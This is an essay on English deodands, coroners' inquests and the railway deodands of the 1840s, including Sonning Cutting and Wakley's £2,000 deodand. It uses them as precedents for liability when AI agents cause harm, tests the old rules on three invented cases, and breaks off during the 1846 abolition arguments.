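# Deodands and early railway accident law as precedents for AI harm liability

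## Accidental death before the railways, and three AI cases to test the law on

English law has had several ways of deciding who pays for an accident. For centuries the Crown could take an object or animal that had caused a person's death, called a deodand. Juries used this power against railway companies in the 1830s and 1840s. In August 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of the dead a right to sue. Judges and legislators later developed rules about carelessness, employers and their workers, dangerous machines, and payments that do not depend on fault.

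Some of those rules may now have to cover harm done by AI agents, which are computer systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. Lawyers disagree about how well the old rules fit. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, argues that responsibility should move from an agent's user towards its maker as the agent becomes more independent. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI mostly resembles ordinary products and that existing law needs only targeted changes. The railways raised a similar problem, because companies were running a powerful new machine that killed people by accident.

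### The coroner and the inquest jury

In England, sudden or unexplained deaths were investigated by the coroner, a local officer whose post dates from 1194. Medieval coroners also protected the Crown's interests in a county, including shipwrecks, treasure trove and royal fish (Surrey County Council, *Coroner's records*). By the nineteenth century they dealt mainly with deaths. Local freeholders elected most coroners until 1888. *Death's Gatekeepers* (Watson, 2016) counts only about 330 coroners in England and Wales, at a time when several hundred thousand people died there each year.

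A coroner could hold an inquest only after somebody, usually a parish officer, reported a death. A jury of local men then viewed the body, heard witnesses and decided whether the death was natural, an accident, a suicide or a homicide. From 1752 to 1860 coroners earned a fee for each inquest, £1 at first and £1 6s 8d from 1837, plus nine pence a mile for travel one way. County magistrates sometimes refused to pay for inquests they thought unnecessary. From 1836 the coroner could also pay a doctor up to £2 2s to examine the body and give evidence.

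An inquest jury might sit in a public house with the dead person's neighbours looking on. *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* (Kirton-Darling) quotes a description of the inquest as the only court in which working-class people could be jurors. But the coroner had to abide by the jury's decision, *Prosecuting Homicide on the Coroner's Inquisition* (Watson, 2018) explains, and the jury's written finding had the same standing as a formal accusation by a grand jury, the body that normally decided whether a criminal case should go to trial. An inquest jury could therefore put someone on trial for murder by itself.

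Convictions on an inquest's finding alone were rare. Watson finds just one at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1730 and 1760. In another case, in the 1820s, a Welsh grand jury decided that Samuel Roberts had no case to answer, but he was prosecuted on the inquest's finding anyway and transported to Australia for life. Watson takes such disagreements between inquests and grand juries as a sign that local people and the county elite had different ideas about blame.

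The Queen's Bench (the King's Bench when a king reigned), the senior common-law court, had authority over inquests. Its chief justice was also "the sovereign or chief coroner of all England", according to an old law-dictionary entry, *Coroner*. The court could quash an inquest jury's finding, and a slip in the paperwork might be enough. Lord Campbell, who promoted the 1846 legislation, told the House of Lords that a coroner could hardly conduct an inquiry correctly enough for it to survive in the Queen's Bench (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). He was arguing for a change in the law, so he had reason to put the point strongly.

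### Punishing a wrong and paying for it

An inquest jury could accuse a person of a crime, but awarding damages to a victim was a matter for the civil courts. This reflected a distinction that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described in *Blackstone on the Absolute Rights of Individuals* between private wrongs, which infringe the rights of individuals and are civil injuries, and public wrongs, which affect the whole community and are crimes.

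One act can be both a crime and a civil wrong. A criminal court fits the penalty to the offender's guilt, and a fine goes to the Crown, so a £1,000 fine on a coach owner would give a dead passenger's widow nothing. A civil court tries to give the victim a sum equal to the loss. The two amounts can differ greatly, since a moment's inattention may cost someone a lifetime's earnings, and a vicious act may by luck do no damage.

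### Why a death gave the family no claim

People who survived an accident could sue over it. In *Calver v. Eames*, a tailor was riding on the outside of the night mail from Portsmouth to London when it began to race a rival coach. The mail tried to overtake where the road was too narrow, ran up a bank and turned over, breaking the tailor's leg in two places. He sued the coach's proprietor, alleging that the proprietor's servant had driven negligently. If the fall had killed him, his family could not have brought that claim.

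Two separate rules led to this result. *Wrongful Death* (Smedley, 1960) distinguishes them because lawyers have often confused them. The first was that a personal claim died with the person. A man with a broken leg could sue for his pain and lost wages, but if he died, his executors could not take over the claim. The second was that killing a human being was no ground for damages, so people with losses of their own, such as a widow who had lived on the dead man's wages, could not claim for them.

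Abolishing the first rule would not have helped her much, because his executors could have claimed for his weeks of pain but not for her years without support. The rule largely lasted until an Act of 1934. The Law Commission's *Claims for Wrongful Death* (1999) explains that, under that Act, a dead person's estate can recover for losses suffered before the death, including pain, medical bills and missed earnings.

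The usual authority for the second rule is *Baker v Bolton and others*, from December 1808. A husband and wife were on the roof of a stage-coach when it overturned. He was bruised, and she was badly hurt and, according to Casemine's summary, *Baker v. Bolton & Ors*, died in hospital about a month later. The husband sued the proprietors for his own injuries, his grief, and the loss of his wife's "comfort, fellowship, and assistance".

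The judge, Lord Ellenborough, told the jury that they could consider the husband's bruises, his distress and the loss of his wife's company, but the last two only up to her death about a month later. The death itself "could not be complained of as an injury". The jury awarded £100. If she had died on the road, he could have claimed nothing for the loss of her company.

The report of the case is half a page long, and Ellenborough cites no authority and gives no reason. The ruling is also hard to square with *Jones v Perry* (1796), in which a parent recovered £30 after a dog's bite killed a child. One reason lawyers later gave was that a killing was a felony, a serious crime against the Crown, and that the felony absorbed the private claim. That might explain the rule in a murder case, but it poorly explains a case about an ordinary driving mistake, which was not a felony. Another was that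 a human life was too valuable to price. Under that reasoning, which Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, called "fantastical" in the Hansard debate of 1846, the courts awarded nothing for a life because they could not award an infinite sum.

Courts followed the rule anyway. Until 1846 relatives could generally recover damages only if they had an independent claim, which the Law Commission considers unlikely. Its example is a 1909 case in which a husband won damages after his wife died of food poisoning. He had bought the food himself, so the seller had broken a contract with him.

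Campbell's own illustration was simpler. A man whose leg was broken through the carelessness of a coach proprietor or a railway company had a remedy, but there was none if worse carelessness killed him, so a fatal accident cost the proprietor less than an injury.

### Four terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which the injured person normally has to prove. Strict liability is liability for causing harm, whether or not the defendant was careless. Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. No-fault compensation is a fixed payment for injury that does not require a finding that anyone was at fault.

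The tailor's accident shows how they differ. In a negligence claim, he has to prove that the driver raced or was otherwise careless. Vicarious liability then lets him collect from the proprietor, who is much more likely than the driver to have the money. Under strict liability, he would have to prove only that the coach injured him. Under a no-fault scheme, he would submit proof of his broken leg and receive the amount the scheme pays for that injury.

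Negligence law requires only reasonable care. Courts consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm and, as Interface notes, industry standards and best practice. A defendant who did what careful people in the trade normally do therefore has a good answer to a negligence claim, however large the loss.

### What an AI agent is, and who is behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other systems or the world without needing approval for each step. An agent can open files, run programs, place orders or move goods around a warehouse, as well as produce text for someone to read as a chatbot does, because programmers have connected its model to outside tools.

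An AI system's behaviour is harder to predict than that of older software. Herbosch compares a traditional program to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone puts in a coin and presses a button because a programmer specified that response. A spam filter that has learned from examples applies rules that no programmer wrote. Agents are far less predictable, because their makers do not specify in advance how they will reach a goal.

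By late 2026 the best AI agents often complete, without help, programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some of them work in large teams. Interface wrote in April 2025 that even the most advanced agents on the market needed regular check-ins with their users, which is no longer true. The best agents still make mistakes, and the methods for keeping them to their instructions are imperfect.

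Three parties usually stand behind an agent. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a product on that model and offers it to customers, and so has a large say in which tools the agent can use and when it must stop for approval. The user, who may be a person or a firm, sets the task and often grants access to the files or accounts involved. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and other firms may gather the data, design the interface or adjust the model. A brief from Interface describes this as a problem of "many hands", in which a victim may be unable to prove that any particular contributor caused the harm. The brief adds that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations.

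Three invented cases, with round figures, give the legal rules something definite to work on.

### The deleted records

A firm tells its coding agent to tidy its storage. The agent deletes business records that belong to one of the firm's suppliers, and the supplier loses £400,000. The developer followed accepted practice in testing the model, as did the deployer in setting its permissions and the firm in wording the task and granting access.

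The supplier chose neither the agent nor the task. If it has to prove negligence, it will struggle to find anyone who was negligent. The kind of loss may also be a problem, because claims of this sort typically require material damage. Interface lists "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without injury to a person or property, among the harms from AI that are hard to fit into such claims. Lawyers could dispute whether deleted records count as damaged property.

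### The delivery van

A self-driving delivery van worth £60,000 kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian earned £36,000 a year and spent £24,000 of it on a partner and two children. Counting 25 years of that support, the family loses £600,000, ten times the value of the van.

The £600,000 covers only pecuniary loss, meaning loss measurable in money, and includes nothing for grief. Courts also multiply a yearly sum, as the Law Commission sets out, but by less than the full number of years. They do this because the family receives the money early and can invest it, and because the dead person might have stopped earning for some other reason. The undiscounted figure keeps the arithmetic easy, but a real award would probably be smaller.

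The yearly sum is realistic because it is two-thirds of the pedestrian's earnings, the share courts have conventionally used for a husband supporting his wife after their children have grown up. While the children are still dependent, the convention is three-quarters, which here would be £27,000. This section leaves open whether anyone was careless, because carelessness affects the outcome under only some of the rules.

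### The untraceable agent

Somebody downloads a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model, and sets up an agent on rented computers. The agent takes £2 million from strangers' accounts, and nobody can find the operator.

A downloaded copy runs without the developer's help, so the developer has no customer account to close and may not know the copy exists. Tracing the operator might not get the money back either. An operator who has already spent it would probably be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay court-awarded damages, and so little deterred by them. The victims could instead seek compensation from the developer of the model, the company that rented out the computers, or the banks that held the accounts. Each of these probably has money, but none of them gave the agent its task.

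## What a deodand was and how juries used it

The word "deodand" comes from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". In theory the king's almoner, the clergyman in charge of royal charity, sold the forfeited thing and gave the proceeds to the poor.

The legal writer Fitzherbert's definition, quoted by Kirton-Darling, covers any "moveable thing not fixed to the freehold", alive or not. The freehold is land and whatever is attached to it, so a horse, a cart, a ship or a cask of ginger could be a deodand, but a house could not. The thing also had to have "moved to the death", in the words of an old lawyers' maxim, and it was hard to decide what met that requirement.

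Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, first published in 1765, says that only a jury of twelve could declare a deodand. The jury also valued the object. Even a formal charge of homicide named the weapon and its value, such as a penknife worth sixpence, so that the Crown could claim it. But kings had granted or sold the right to collect deodands to lords of manors, bishops and towns, and by Blackstone's time most deodands went to these local holders.

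Lawyers disagreed about whether an owner could choose to pay the value the jury had set on the object instead of handing it over. Money was easier to collect, and many records list the deodand simply as a sum of money. A shilling was 12 pence (12d.), and a pound was 20 shillings (20s.).

Legislation gave little guidance on these points. A royal text of 1275–76 on the duties of coroners mentions horses, boats and carts "whereby any are slain" but does not define a deodand. The word did not appear in a statute again until 1833.

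### The rules

Under Blackstone's main rule, what the owner forfeited depended on whether the thing was moving. If a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart, fell off and died, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart was moving and a wheel ran over him, the owner forfeited the wheel, the cart and the load, because the weight of the cart and load on the wheel had made the injury worse.

The self-driving delivery van from the first section was moving when it killed the pedestrian, so under this rule the owner would lose the van and the parcels in it. The Crown would get at least £60,000, and the pedestrian's partner and children would have no right to any of it. There would be no deodand for the deleted records or the stolen £2 million, because nobody died in those cases.

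Children were an exception, though writers disagree about how broad the exception was. Blackstone says there was no deodand when a child too young to have discretion died in a fall from a cart or horse that was standing still. If a moving cart ran over the child, the owner still forfeited the cart. *Crown and Community* (Murray, 2013), a study of coroners between 1580 and 1630, gives a broader rule that nothing was forfeited if the victim was under 14.

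Murray also finds that Sussex juries valued deodands anyway when young children died. In 1593 a plough ran over an 11-year-old boy who was driving the steers that pulled it, and the jury priced the four steers at 49s. and the plough at 12d. In 1612 a small cart crushed a 12-year-old boy in the street, and the jury valued it at 2s. 6d. The plough and the cart were moving, so these juries broke no rule on Blackstone's version. A 1620 case is harder to explain because the object had not moved. A six-year-old girl dropped the baby she was holding into a tub of scalding water, and the jury priced the tub at 12d.

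If someone fell from a vessel in fresh water and drowned, the vessel and its cargo were "in strictness" a deodand. Blackstone says a death on the high seas did not create a deodand, because the common-law courts had no jurisdiction there.

None of these rules required the owner to have done anything wrong. Blackstone gives the example of a man who killed someone with a sword borrowed from his neighbour. The neighbour lost the sword even if he had known nothing about the killing.

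### How juries chose the object

Applied strictly, the rules could ruin a carter or a shipowner over an accident that was nobody's fault. Juries could avoid this by setting a low price on the object, or by describing the death so that the blame fell on something cheap. *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) gives several examples from medieval inquests.

In 1377 William Wanter died at a fulling mill, a water-powered mill for finishing cloth, at Stoke Goldington in Buckinghamshire. The jury declared only the moving part of the mill a deodand and valued it at 3 shillings. Butler points out that this let the miller pay a fine and keep his livelihood.

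In 1386 Maynard Fanyeheline, a ten-year-old German boy, had an epileptic seizure on board a ship at Boston in Lincolnshire. He fell, hit his head on some rocks and died two days later. The jury could have named the ship as the deodand, but it chose the rocks and valued them at 4d. The choice was legally very odd, since rocks neither move nor count as movable goods, but it let the owner keep the ship.

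In another London case, in 1378, a shipman was standing on a heap of manure to untie a boat when the heap collapsed and threw him into the Thames. The jury found that the boat had not moved, and that the bottom of the heap had caused his death and was worth nothing.

Jurors did not always try to keep the price low. In November 1336 a drunk sailor named Elias Ide climbed the mast of his ship, slipped while coming down a rope and died. The jurors stated that only the rope had been moving, which shows that they knew the rule about motion and could use it to protect the ship. But they valued the rope at 10s., more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they were punishing the shipmaster for failing to control his crew.

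Butler also suspects that the owner lost the whole ship, because a former sheriff of London owned it a year later, when the city supplied it for the king's war against the French. This evidence is weak, since the sheriff might have bought the ship or owned it all along.

The finding on a ladder at Cauldwell church, in Bedfordshire, also makes little sense as a statement about causes. In August 1272 William le Cupere was working on the church when he saw two pigeons in the belfry. He climbed in after them, fell through an opening and died the next day. The jury declared his ladder a deodand, worth 6d., although he had climbed off it before he fell. The same record includes a fine on the prior of Cauldwell for taking the ladder without permission. Kirton-Darling suggests that the jury was holding the prior partly responsible for the death, as a kind of informal safety penalty, though the record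 does not link the prior to the death.

Juries also loosely applied the rule that a deodand had to be movable. When William Bonefaunt fell from the top of a staircase in London, the jury valued the stair at 6d. In 1324 Elena Gubbe fell into the Thames while fetching water, and the jury named the wharf stair as the deodand, valued it at 4d., and ignored her water jugs.

The legal historian Anna Pervukhin, whose work Kirton-Darling follows, concludes from findings like these that juries largely made the law of deodand. Writers such as Staunford, Coke and Hale then tried to derive principles from the juries' inconsistent decisions. Pervukhin thinks Staunford invented the exception for children by accident, when he mistook a gap in the coroners' records for a rule. The records contained few deodands for children because most young children died at home and jurors did not want to take property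 from grieving parents.

The king could also show mercy. In 1275 a servant of William le Roter of Shrewsbury died when an overloaded cart broke open and spilled brushwood on him. Le Roter pleaded that he could not support his wife and children without the cart and horses, worth 33s. 1d., and the king returned them. But owners could not count on mercy, and some fled. After a passenger drowned in a storm in 1367, John Sevar apparently left with his ship before the jury could declare it a deodand.

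### The shipowners' petitions

Shipowners had the most to lose, and the House of Commons complained to the Crown on their behalf several times between 1377 and 1399. According to a 1377 petition in The National Archives, when anyone fell from a ship into the sea and died, the king or a local lord took the ship, which harmed mariners and the royal navy. The Crown replied that there should be no such deodands at sea, but that cases in fresh water were left to the king's grace. Shipowners evidently could not rely on Blackstone's rule about the high sea before then.

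In October 1377 the Commons asked the king to abolish the custom for ships. According to Butler, they said that forfeitures had ruined many owners, who could no longer afford to build or repair vessels. The king kept the right but offered to make exceptions, answering that he would readily help any owner who pleaded his own case, "saving always his regality".

The Commons tried again in 1381. This time they warned that the deodand made men reluctant to build ships and would eventually destroy the fleet, and that it frightened off foreign merchants, who had no such custom at home. In one case, some men in a small boat at Great Yarmouth ran into the anchor cable of the *Fredeland*, a German merchant ship, at night and drowned. Officials seized the ship and everything in it, although it was at anchor and its crew did not know about the accident. Parliament ruled in 1383 that the ship was not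 a deodand.

In 1399 the Commons complained about the loss of flat-bottomed boats that carried goods on the Thames. They said so many had become deodands after a rope or mast broke that nobody dared to build them, and that food in London cost more as a result. Butler reports no answer from the Crown.

The petitioners wanted to keep their property and gave no count of ships lost or not built, so their claims about the fleet are weak evidence on their own. But the rule did give people a reason not to own ships, since an owner could lose a ship and its cargo because a drunk passenger fell overboard, which no amount of care would reliably prevent. The size of the loss also depended on the value of the property rather than on anyone's fault, so a careful man with an expensive boat risked more than a reckless man with a cheap one.

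### Related practices

The deodand resembles an older English custom, noxal surrender, in which the owner of a thing that had killed someone gave it to the dead person's relatives. Under a law of King Alfred's, for example, if a man accidentally killed another while they were felling a tree together, the relatives got the tree. Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, follows earlier historians in treating the surrender as a ransom to prevent revenge killings rather than as compensation for the death. Roman law had a version for animals and slaves but no direct parallel for lifeless objects. Unlike noxal surrender, the deodand gave the relatives no claim to the thing.

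Kirton-Darling stresses that the jury's task at an English inquest was to explain a death, and that nobody charged the ox or cart that had caused it. The jury's explanation might or might not lead to a deodand, but nobody executed the ox. Continental courts, by contrast, sometimes put animals on trial for killing people, and ancient Athens had a court that tried stones and pieces of iron.

A deodand also differed from a fine. Medieval courts constantly fined people for things they had done, and Magna Carta required the penalty to match the gravity of the offence. The amount of a deodand depended only on the value of the thing.

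### Why take the thing at all?

The best-known explanation is that people thought the object was guilty. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that much of the law of liability grew out of a desire for revenge, at first against whatever had visibly done the harm. He thought motion mattered because it made a thing seem alive. He pointed to a rule that if a horse struck a man and its owner sold it before the man died, the buyer lost the horse. Neither that rule nor the forfeiture of the borrowed sword, which Blackstone calls "an accursed thing", is easy to explain as a penalty for carelessness.

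Holmes's theory is less able to explain what officials did next. In 1285 an inquest declared a horse belonging to the Earl of Lincoln a deodand. It was worth 40 marks, or nearly £27, and the earl fled with it. The king eventually pardoned him in return for the 40 marks and a fine. People who believed that a horse was guilty of killing a man would hardly have settled for its price. The historian Geoffrey MacCormack doubts that juries were declaring objects evil.

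Blackstone preferred a religious explanation. Someone who died suddenly had no chance to confess, so the price of the deodand originally paid for masses for the soul. He thought children were excepted because a young child could not sin and so needed no masses. He rejected Hale's explanation, that a child cannot look after itself, because that inability ought to have made the owner more careful.

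Some evidence supports Blackstone's view that deodands were meant to pay for masses for the dead. The king gave one cart, with its four horses and its load of wool and cheese, to London friars in 1281, and another to friars at Huntingdon in 1302. But a child killed by a moving cart needed masses no more than a child who fell from a standing one, and only the owner of the moving cart lost it. Blackstone had to add a second reason, that accidents with moving carts were partly due to the owner's negligence. Deodands also continued for three hundred years after Protestant reformers rejected purgatory in the sixteenth century. Hockstad cites the argument that they survived because people came to defend them as a deterrent to accidents.

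Deodands may have served a more worldly purpose, raising revenue. In 1313 a merchant's servant drowned near Ely with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The Bishop of Ely, who held the right to deodands there, took the money, but the king made him give it back. Butler calls the bishop's claim a sham because the coins had not caused the fall. A reader commenting on the article defends the claim on the grounds that £50 in silver coin weighed about 50 pounds, enough to drown a man.

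Butler also takes the seizure of cargoes, such as the friars' wool and cheese, as a sign of greed. That may be unfair too, because Blackstone's rule for moving carts included the load. But Blackstone was writing nearly five centuries later, and the rule may have begun as an excuse for the practice. The Crown's firm refusal to give up the right when the Commons asked is stronger evidence that revenue mattered. Murray notes that in Sussex the royal almoner kept part of the proceeds, and almoners sometimes sued when they suspected that a jury had set the price too low. Revenue explains why kings and bishops wanted deodands, but not why jurors, who received none of the money, kept finding them.

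Jurors may sometimes have used the deodand to punish carelessness. That would explain the expensive rope, and perhaps the ladder. It would also explain some of the Sussex cases, where the historian Carol Loar thinks juries were punishing owners for their part in a child's death. In 1589 a Sussex jury set a deodand of £3 on the machinery of an iron forge after a small child fell into the stream and died under the water-wheel, although the jury found that the workman had meant no harm. But juries also named things whose owners had done nothing wrong, and an inquest did not have to ask whether the owner was careless.

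Juries also used deodands to help the bereaved. In London in 1825 the widow of a hairdresser received the £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run him over. A labourer's widow received £10 for the cask of ginger he had been carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1833 a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a widow by threatening him with a deodand. After the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 when his parachute failed, the Treasury agreed to release the parachute to a fund for his widow, though she never collected it.

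The legal historian Teresa Sutton thinks it "quite possible" that the deodand began as compensation and later became forfeiture. MacCormack thinks the evidence allows no definite conclusion about its origins. These four cases all come from the deodand's last decades, and medieval coroners' records seldom say where the money went. The widows also depended on somebody's generosity, because they could not demand anything.

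In the Middle Ages, a bereaved family could lose its own property as a deodand. In one miracle story, Robert and Leticia Russell's oxcart crushed their son Geoffrey. Afraid of losing the cart and the oxen, they hid his body in bed, told no one and prayed to Saint Thomas de Cantilupe, who, according to the story, brought the boy back to life. The story made sense only to an audience that knew why parents might hide a child's death from the coroner.

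None of these explanations fits all the cases. Pervukhin's account suggests this is because the same power served different aims. The Crown wanted to keep a source of income, while juries wanted to spare one neighbour or punish another. Lawyers then looked for a single principle behind the results.

### The seventeenth and eighteenth centuries

Historians disagree about how common deodands were after the Middle Ages. Kirton-Darling describes a traditional account in which they were most common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, faded away between the sixteenth and the eighteenth, and suddenly returned when juries began using them against railway companies.

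Murray's Sussex inquests show that juries there regularly found deodands until at least 1620. Sutton has found "extensive and valuable deodands" in eighteenth-century Holderness, in Yorkshire, and others in Marlborough and Westminster. Pervukhin suggests that juries may have kept finding deodands without attracting official attention. That is plausible, because once a lord or a town owned the right to deodands, the money no longer passed through the Crown's accounts, so royal records would contain little trace of it. A few local studies cannot show how often juries used the power across the country, but they make it unlikely that the juries of the 1830s had to revive a lapsed practice.

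## Railway deaths and the abolition of the deodand in 1846

In April 1833 a train of three wagons carrying sand killed a girl named Jane Hazell on the Canterbury and Whitstable Railway. The inquest jury charged £2 on one wagon and the sand in it, the first railway deodand on record. An 1841 law magazine quoted by Kirton-Darling described deodands rising during 1840 to £500, then £800 and finally £2,000.

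Locomotives cost more than carts, which accounts for some of the increase. The legal historian H. Smith thinks juries had little choice, because an engine that ran someone over had obviously moved to the death and nobody could pretend it was cheap. Kirton-Darling disagrees, because a jury could still set a low price or pick out one part of a train, as Jane Hazell's jury did. Newspapers from 1840 support Kirton-Darling, since they show that jurors often gave reasons for their deodands, usually about the company's conduct.

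### Juries turn the deodand into a penalty

In October 1840 a train from Southampton was standing at Nine Elms, the London terminus of the South-Western Railway, when a second train ran into it and killed a servant named Elizabeth Andrews. The man in charge of the signal lamp had not shown a red light. According to the weekly The Spectator, the jury called the death accidental, put a deodand on the second train's engine and blamed a lack of proper caution. The collision also injured about twenty passengers. Some planned to ask the directors for compensation and to sue if they did not get it, but Andrews's relatives could not sue over her death.

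Juries did not impose a deodand after every railway death. A few weeks earlier, a special train carrying engineers had hit the back of an Eastern Counties train that had stopped at a station opened that day. James Perrey, who was sitting in the last carriage, later died. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death and asked the coroner to reprimand the engine-driver. The Spectator's report mentions no deodand.

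Another jury that autumn objected to a whole class of machine. Thomas Wadeson was steering a steam carriage, part-owned by the engineer Sir George Cayley, on a trial run through London. He hit a bank while avoiding a boy, lost control and crashed through a shop window in Sloane Street. The broken glass cut his leg, which became inflamed, and he died in hospital. The jury put a £10 deodand on the carriage to show that it "disapproved, as dangerous, of the use of such carriages on common roads", as The Spectator reported. A working steam carriage was almost certainly worth more than £10, and the damage to the shop alone came to about £100, so the jury seems to have chosen the figure to express its disapproval.

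Lord Campbell told the House of Lords in February 1845 that juries generally found no deodand when the owner was blameless, and found one when they thought there had been gross negligence. He complained that juries "entirely perverted the law" (Hansard). The old rules did ignore fault, and juries had turned a forfeiture into a fine for carelessness without any change in the law.

In the last five months of 1840, 28 railway accidents "of a public nature" killed 22 people and injured 131, according to Board of Trade figures reproduced on The Peel Web, a history website.

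### Sonning Cutting

The best-known railway deodand followed an accident on the Great Western Railway on Christmas Eve 1841. A goods train left Paddington for Bristol at about 4.30 in the morning. Three third-class passenger carriages ran directly behind the engine and tender, followed by heavily loaded goods wagons. The Spectator reported 37 passengers, most of them stonemasons and their wives. The men had been working in London and were going home for Christmas.

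Shortly before seven the train entered Sonning Cutting, a trench 57 feet deep near Reading. Heavy rain had soaked the sides, and earth had slipped onto the track, covering it two or three feet deep. The engine ran into the earth, left the rails and stopped almost at once. The goods wagons kept moving and crushed the passenger carriages against the tender. Eight people died there, but the engine's crew were unhurt.

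The inquest sat in a nearby inn. The company's chairman and its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, attended, as did Robert Palmer, an MP and the local lord of the manor, who stood to receive any deodand. The coroner wanted to know whether the slip had been sudden or the company had had some warning. A labourer who crossed the cutting twice a day said he had seen the bank bulging and an earlier slip about two weeks before the accident. A railway employee said he and four other men had drained that slip. The company had posted a night watch there but withdrew it once the repair was finished.

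Brunel replied that the fatal slip was a new one, close to the old. He also defended putting the passenger carriages at the front of the goods train, saying that at the back they would have been exposed to any train that ran into it from behind. The collision at Nine Elms shows that this danger was real. But at the front, the passengers had many tons of goods behind them whenever the engine stopped suddenly.

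The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. The coroner, who had been reluctant to accept any deodand, would not disclose the jury's reasons, but they came out later. The jurors blamed the company for placing the passengers so near the engine and for failing to keep a sufficient watch on the cutting.

Accounts of Sonning differ over the number of dead and the size of the deodand because there were two inquests. Richard Woolley, one of the injured, died in hospital in Reading six days after the accident, bringing the deaths to nine. A second jury heard much the same evidence and also found his death accidental. It thought a watchman might have prevented it and recommended moving passenger carriages further from the engine. It imposed another deodand of £100, bringing the total to £1,100.

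The two figures are hard to explain as valuations, because the first jury put £1,000 on the train and the second put £100 on the engine and the same train. They make more sense as penalties, since they come to £125 for each of the first eight deaths and £100 for the ninth.

*The Times* reported that the friends of the nine dead would get £100 each. People began writing to Palmer for the money. He told the newspaper that he might not be entitled to it and that it was too early to discuss sharing it out. He thought the company would probably never pay and that it would be unkind to raise the families' hopes. He was right, because the courts overturned both deodands. The historian Teresa Sutton, whose work Kirton-Darling cites, found no payment to Palmer in the company's accounts, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

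### Why the Queen's Bench quashed large deodands

Railway companies fought deodands from the start. The historian Elisabeth Cawthon found that they almost always sent a lawyer and at least one director to an inquest. If the jury still imposed a large sum, the company could challenge the written finding in the Queen's Bench. Kirton-Darling describes a run of cases in the early 1840s in which the judges struck down large deodands, including one of £800 in 1842, on various technical grounds. A few survived, and one company lost its challenge in 1839. But in August 1846 the government told MPs that the court had quashed deodands "in almost every case", according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*.

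In his 1845 speech, Campbell explained the main legal obstacle to large deodands. He said a deodand applied only to an accidental death, not to one that malice or culpable negligence had made a murder or a manslaughter. A jury that wanted to justify a large sum would naturally record that the company or its men had been grossly negligent. But gross negligence that killed someone was manslaughter, so the jury should have accused the person responsible instead, and the Queen's Bench quashed the finding. Campbell's example was a case that Hansard prints as "The Queen v. Bolwarth".

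A jury could try to avoid this problem by leaving negligence out of its finding. That may be why the coroner at Sonning did not disclose the jury's reasons. But without stated reasons, the £1,000 sum was open to the objection that it was arbitrary.

Campbell's rule is hard to reconcile with the older law, under which the Crown could claim even a murder weapon. In the same speech he gave his own version of the borrowed-sword example, and his bill included a clause to end the practice of valuing the weapon in a murder charge. His account is probably reliable on the practice of the Queen's Bench in his own day, but less so on the earlier law of deodand.

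Different juries could also classify the same accident differently. After two trains collided on the Midland Counties Railway in November 1844, one jury found two men guilty of manslaughter, but juries for other victims had already reached different verdicts (The Spectator). If Campbell was right, whether a deodand was possible could depend on which victim's death a jury was considering.

### Wakley's £2,000 deodand

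The largest deodand of 1840 came from an inquest held by Thomas Wakley, a radical MP and the coroner for Middlesex, into a collision near Harrow that November. A goods train on the London and Birmingham Railway ran into an engine standing on the line, killing Joseph Simpson, who was driving one of the train's two engines, and William Dawson, a fireman.

Most of the evidence was against Simpson. His stoker, Quinlan, testified that a railway policeman had warned them to take care at Harrow, that they had seen a red light there, and that they had had enough time to stop. Simpson kept some steam on while travelling at about 25 miles an hour on a slope. On an earlier trip he had ignored and driven over a red signal board visible for two miles. The driver of the standing engine was also at fault, because he had left it on the line in his stoker's care while he went to a public house for refreshments.

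Wakley told the jurors that a man who ignored every warning, carried a lighted candle into a gunpowder mill, and blew up himself and others was guilty of suicide and murder. They followed his advice and found that Simpson had murdered Dawson and killed himself. They imposed a deodand of £2,000 on two engines and their tenders.

The jurors also criticised the directors, in a statement that The Spectator printed at length. The company had kept Simpson on despite his record, about which its managers knew very little. It had given printed instructions to men who could not read, and had let unqualified men drive engines. The jury wanted better night signals, a way for guards to communicate with drivers, and a trained engineer in charge of every train. An agent for the lord of the manor, who had come to the inquest for this purpose, immediately claimed the £2,000.

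Wakley expected a challenge and took unusual care in preparing the finding. He told the Commons in July 1846 that his solicitors had drawn it up and a lawyer had then spent several days on it. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, revised and approved it. A leading barrister, Serjeant Stephen, then kept it for 48 hours and returned it unchanged, saying that "it would hold water" (Hansard). The Queen's Bench still rejected it, and Wakley said the judges had treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

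He did not tell MPs why the court had objected, and he left out the murder verdict, which may have been the reason. Under Campbell's rule, a jury could not call Dawson's death a murder and also impose a deodand for it. But several eminent lawyers had read the document and seen nothing wrong, so either the rule was less settled than Campbell suggested or the court objected on other grounds.

The £2,000 deodand was meant to penalise the company, whose directors had employed a dangerous driver and failed to enforce their own rules, though this did not make them guilty of Dawson's murder. If the murder verdict did defeat the deodand, the company escaped the penalty because its driver had behaved so badly. On Campbell's account, the company could have paid more if the driver had been merely careless.

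### The case for abolition

Campbell began his 1845 speech by ridiculing the deodand. He said that a bell that fell from a steeple and killed someone was exempt because the church had consecrated it. He also thought it strange that Protestant England should keep a law designed to pay for masses when Catholic countries had abolished theirs. Nobody disputed that the deodand was old and odd, but the stronger arguments for abolishing it were about how it worked.

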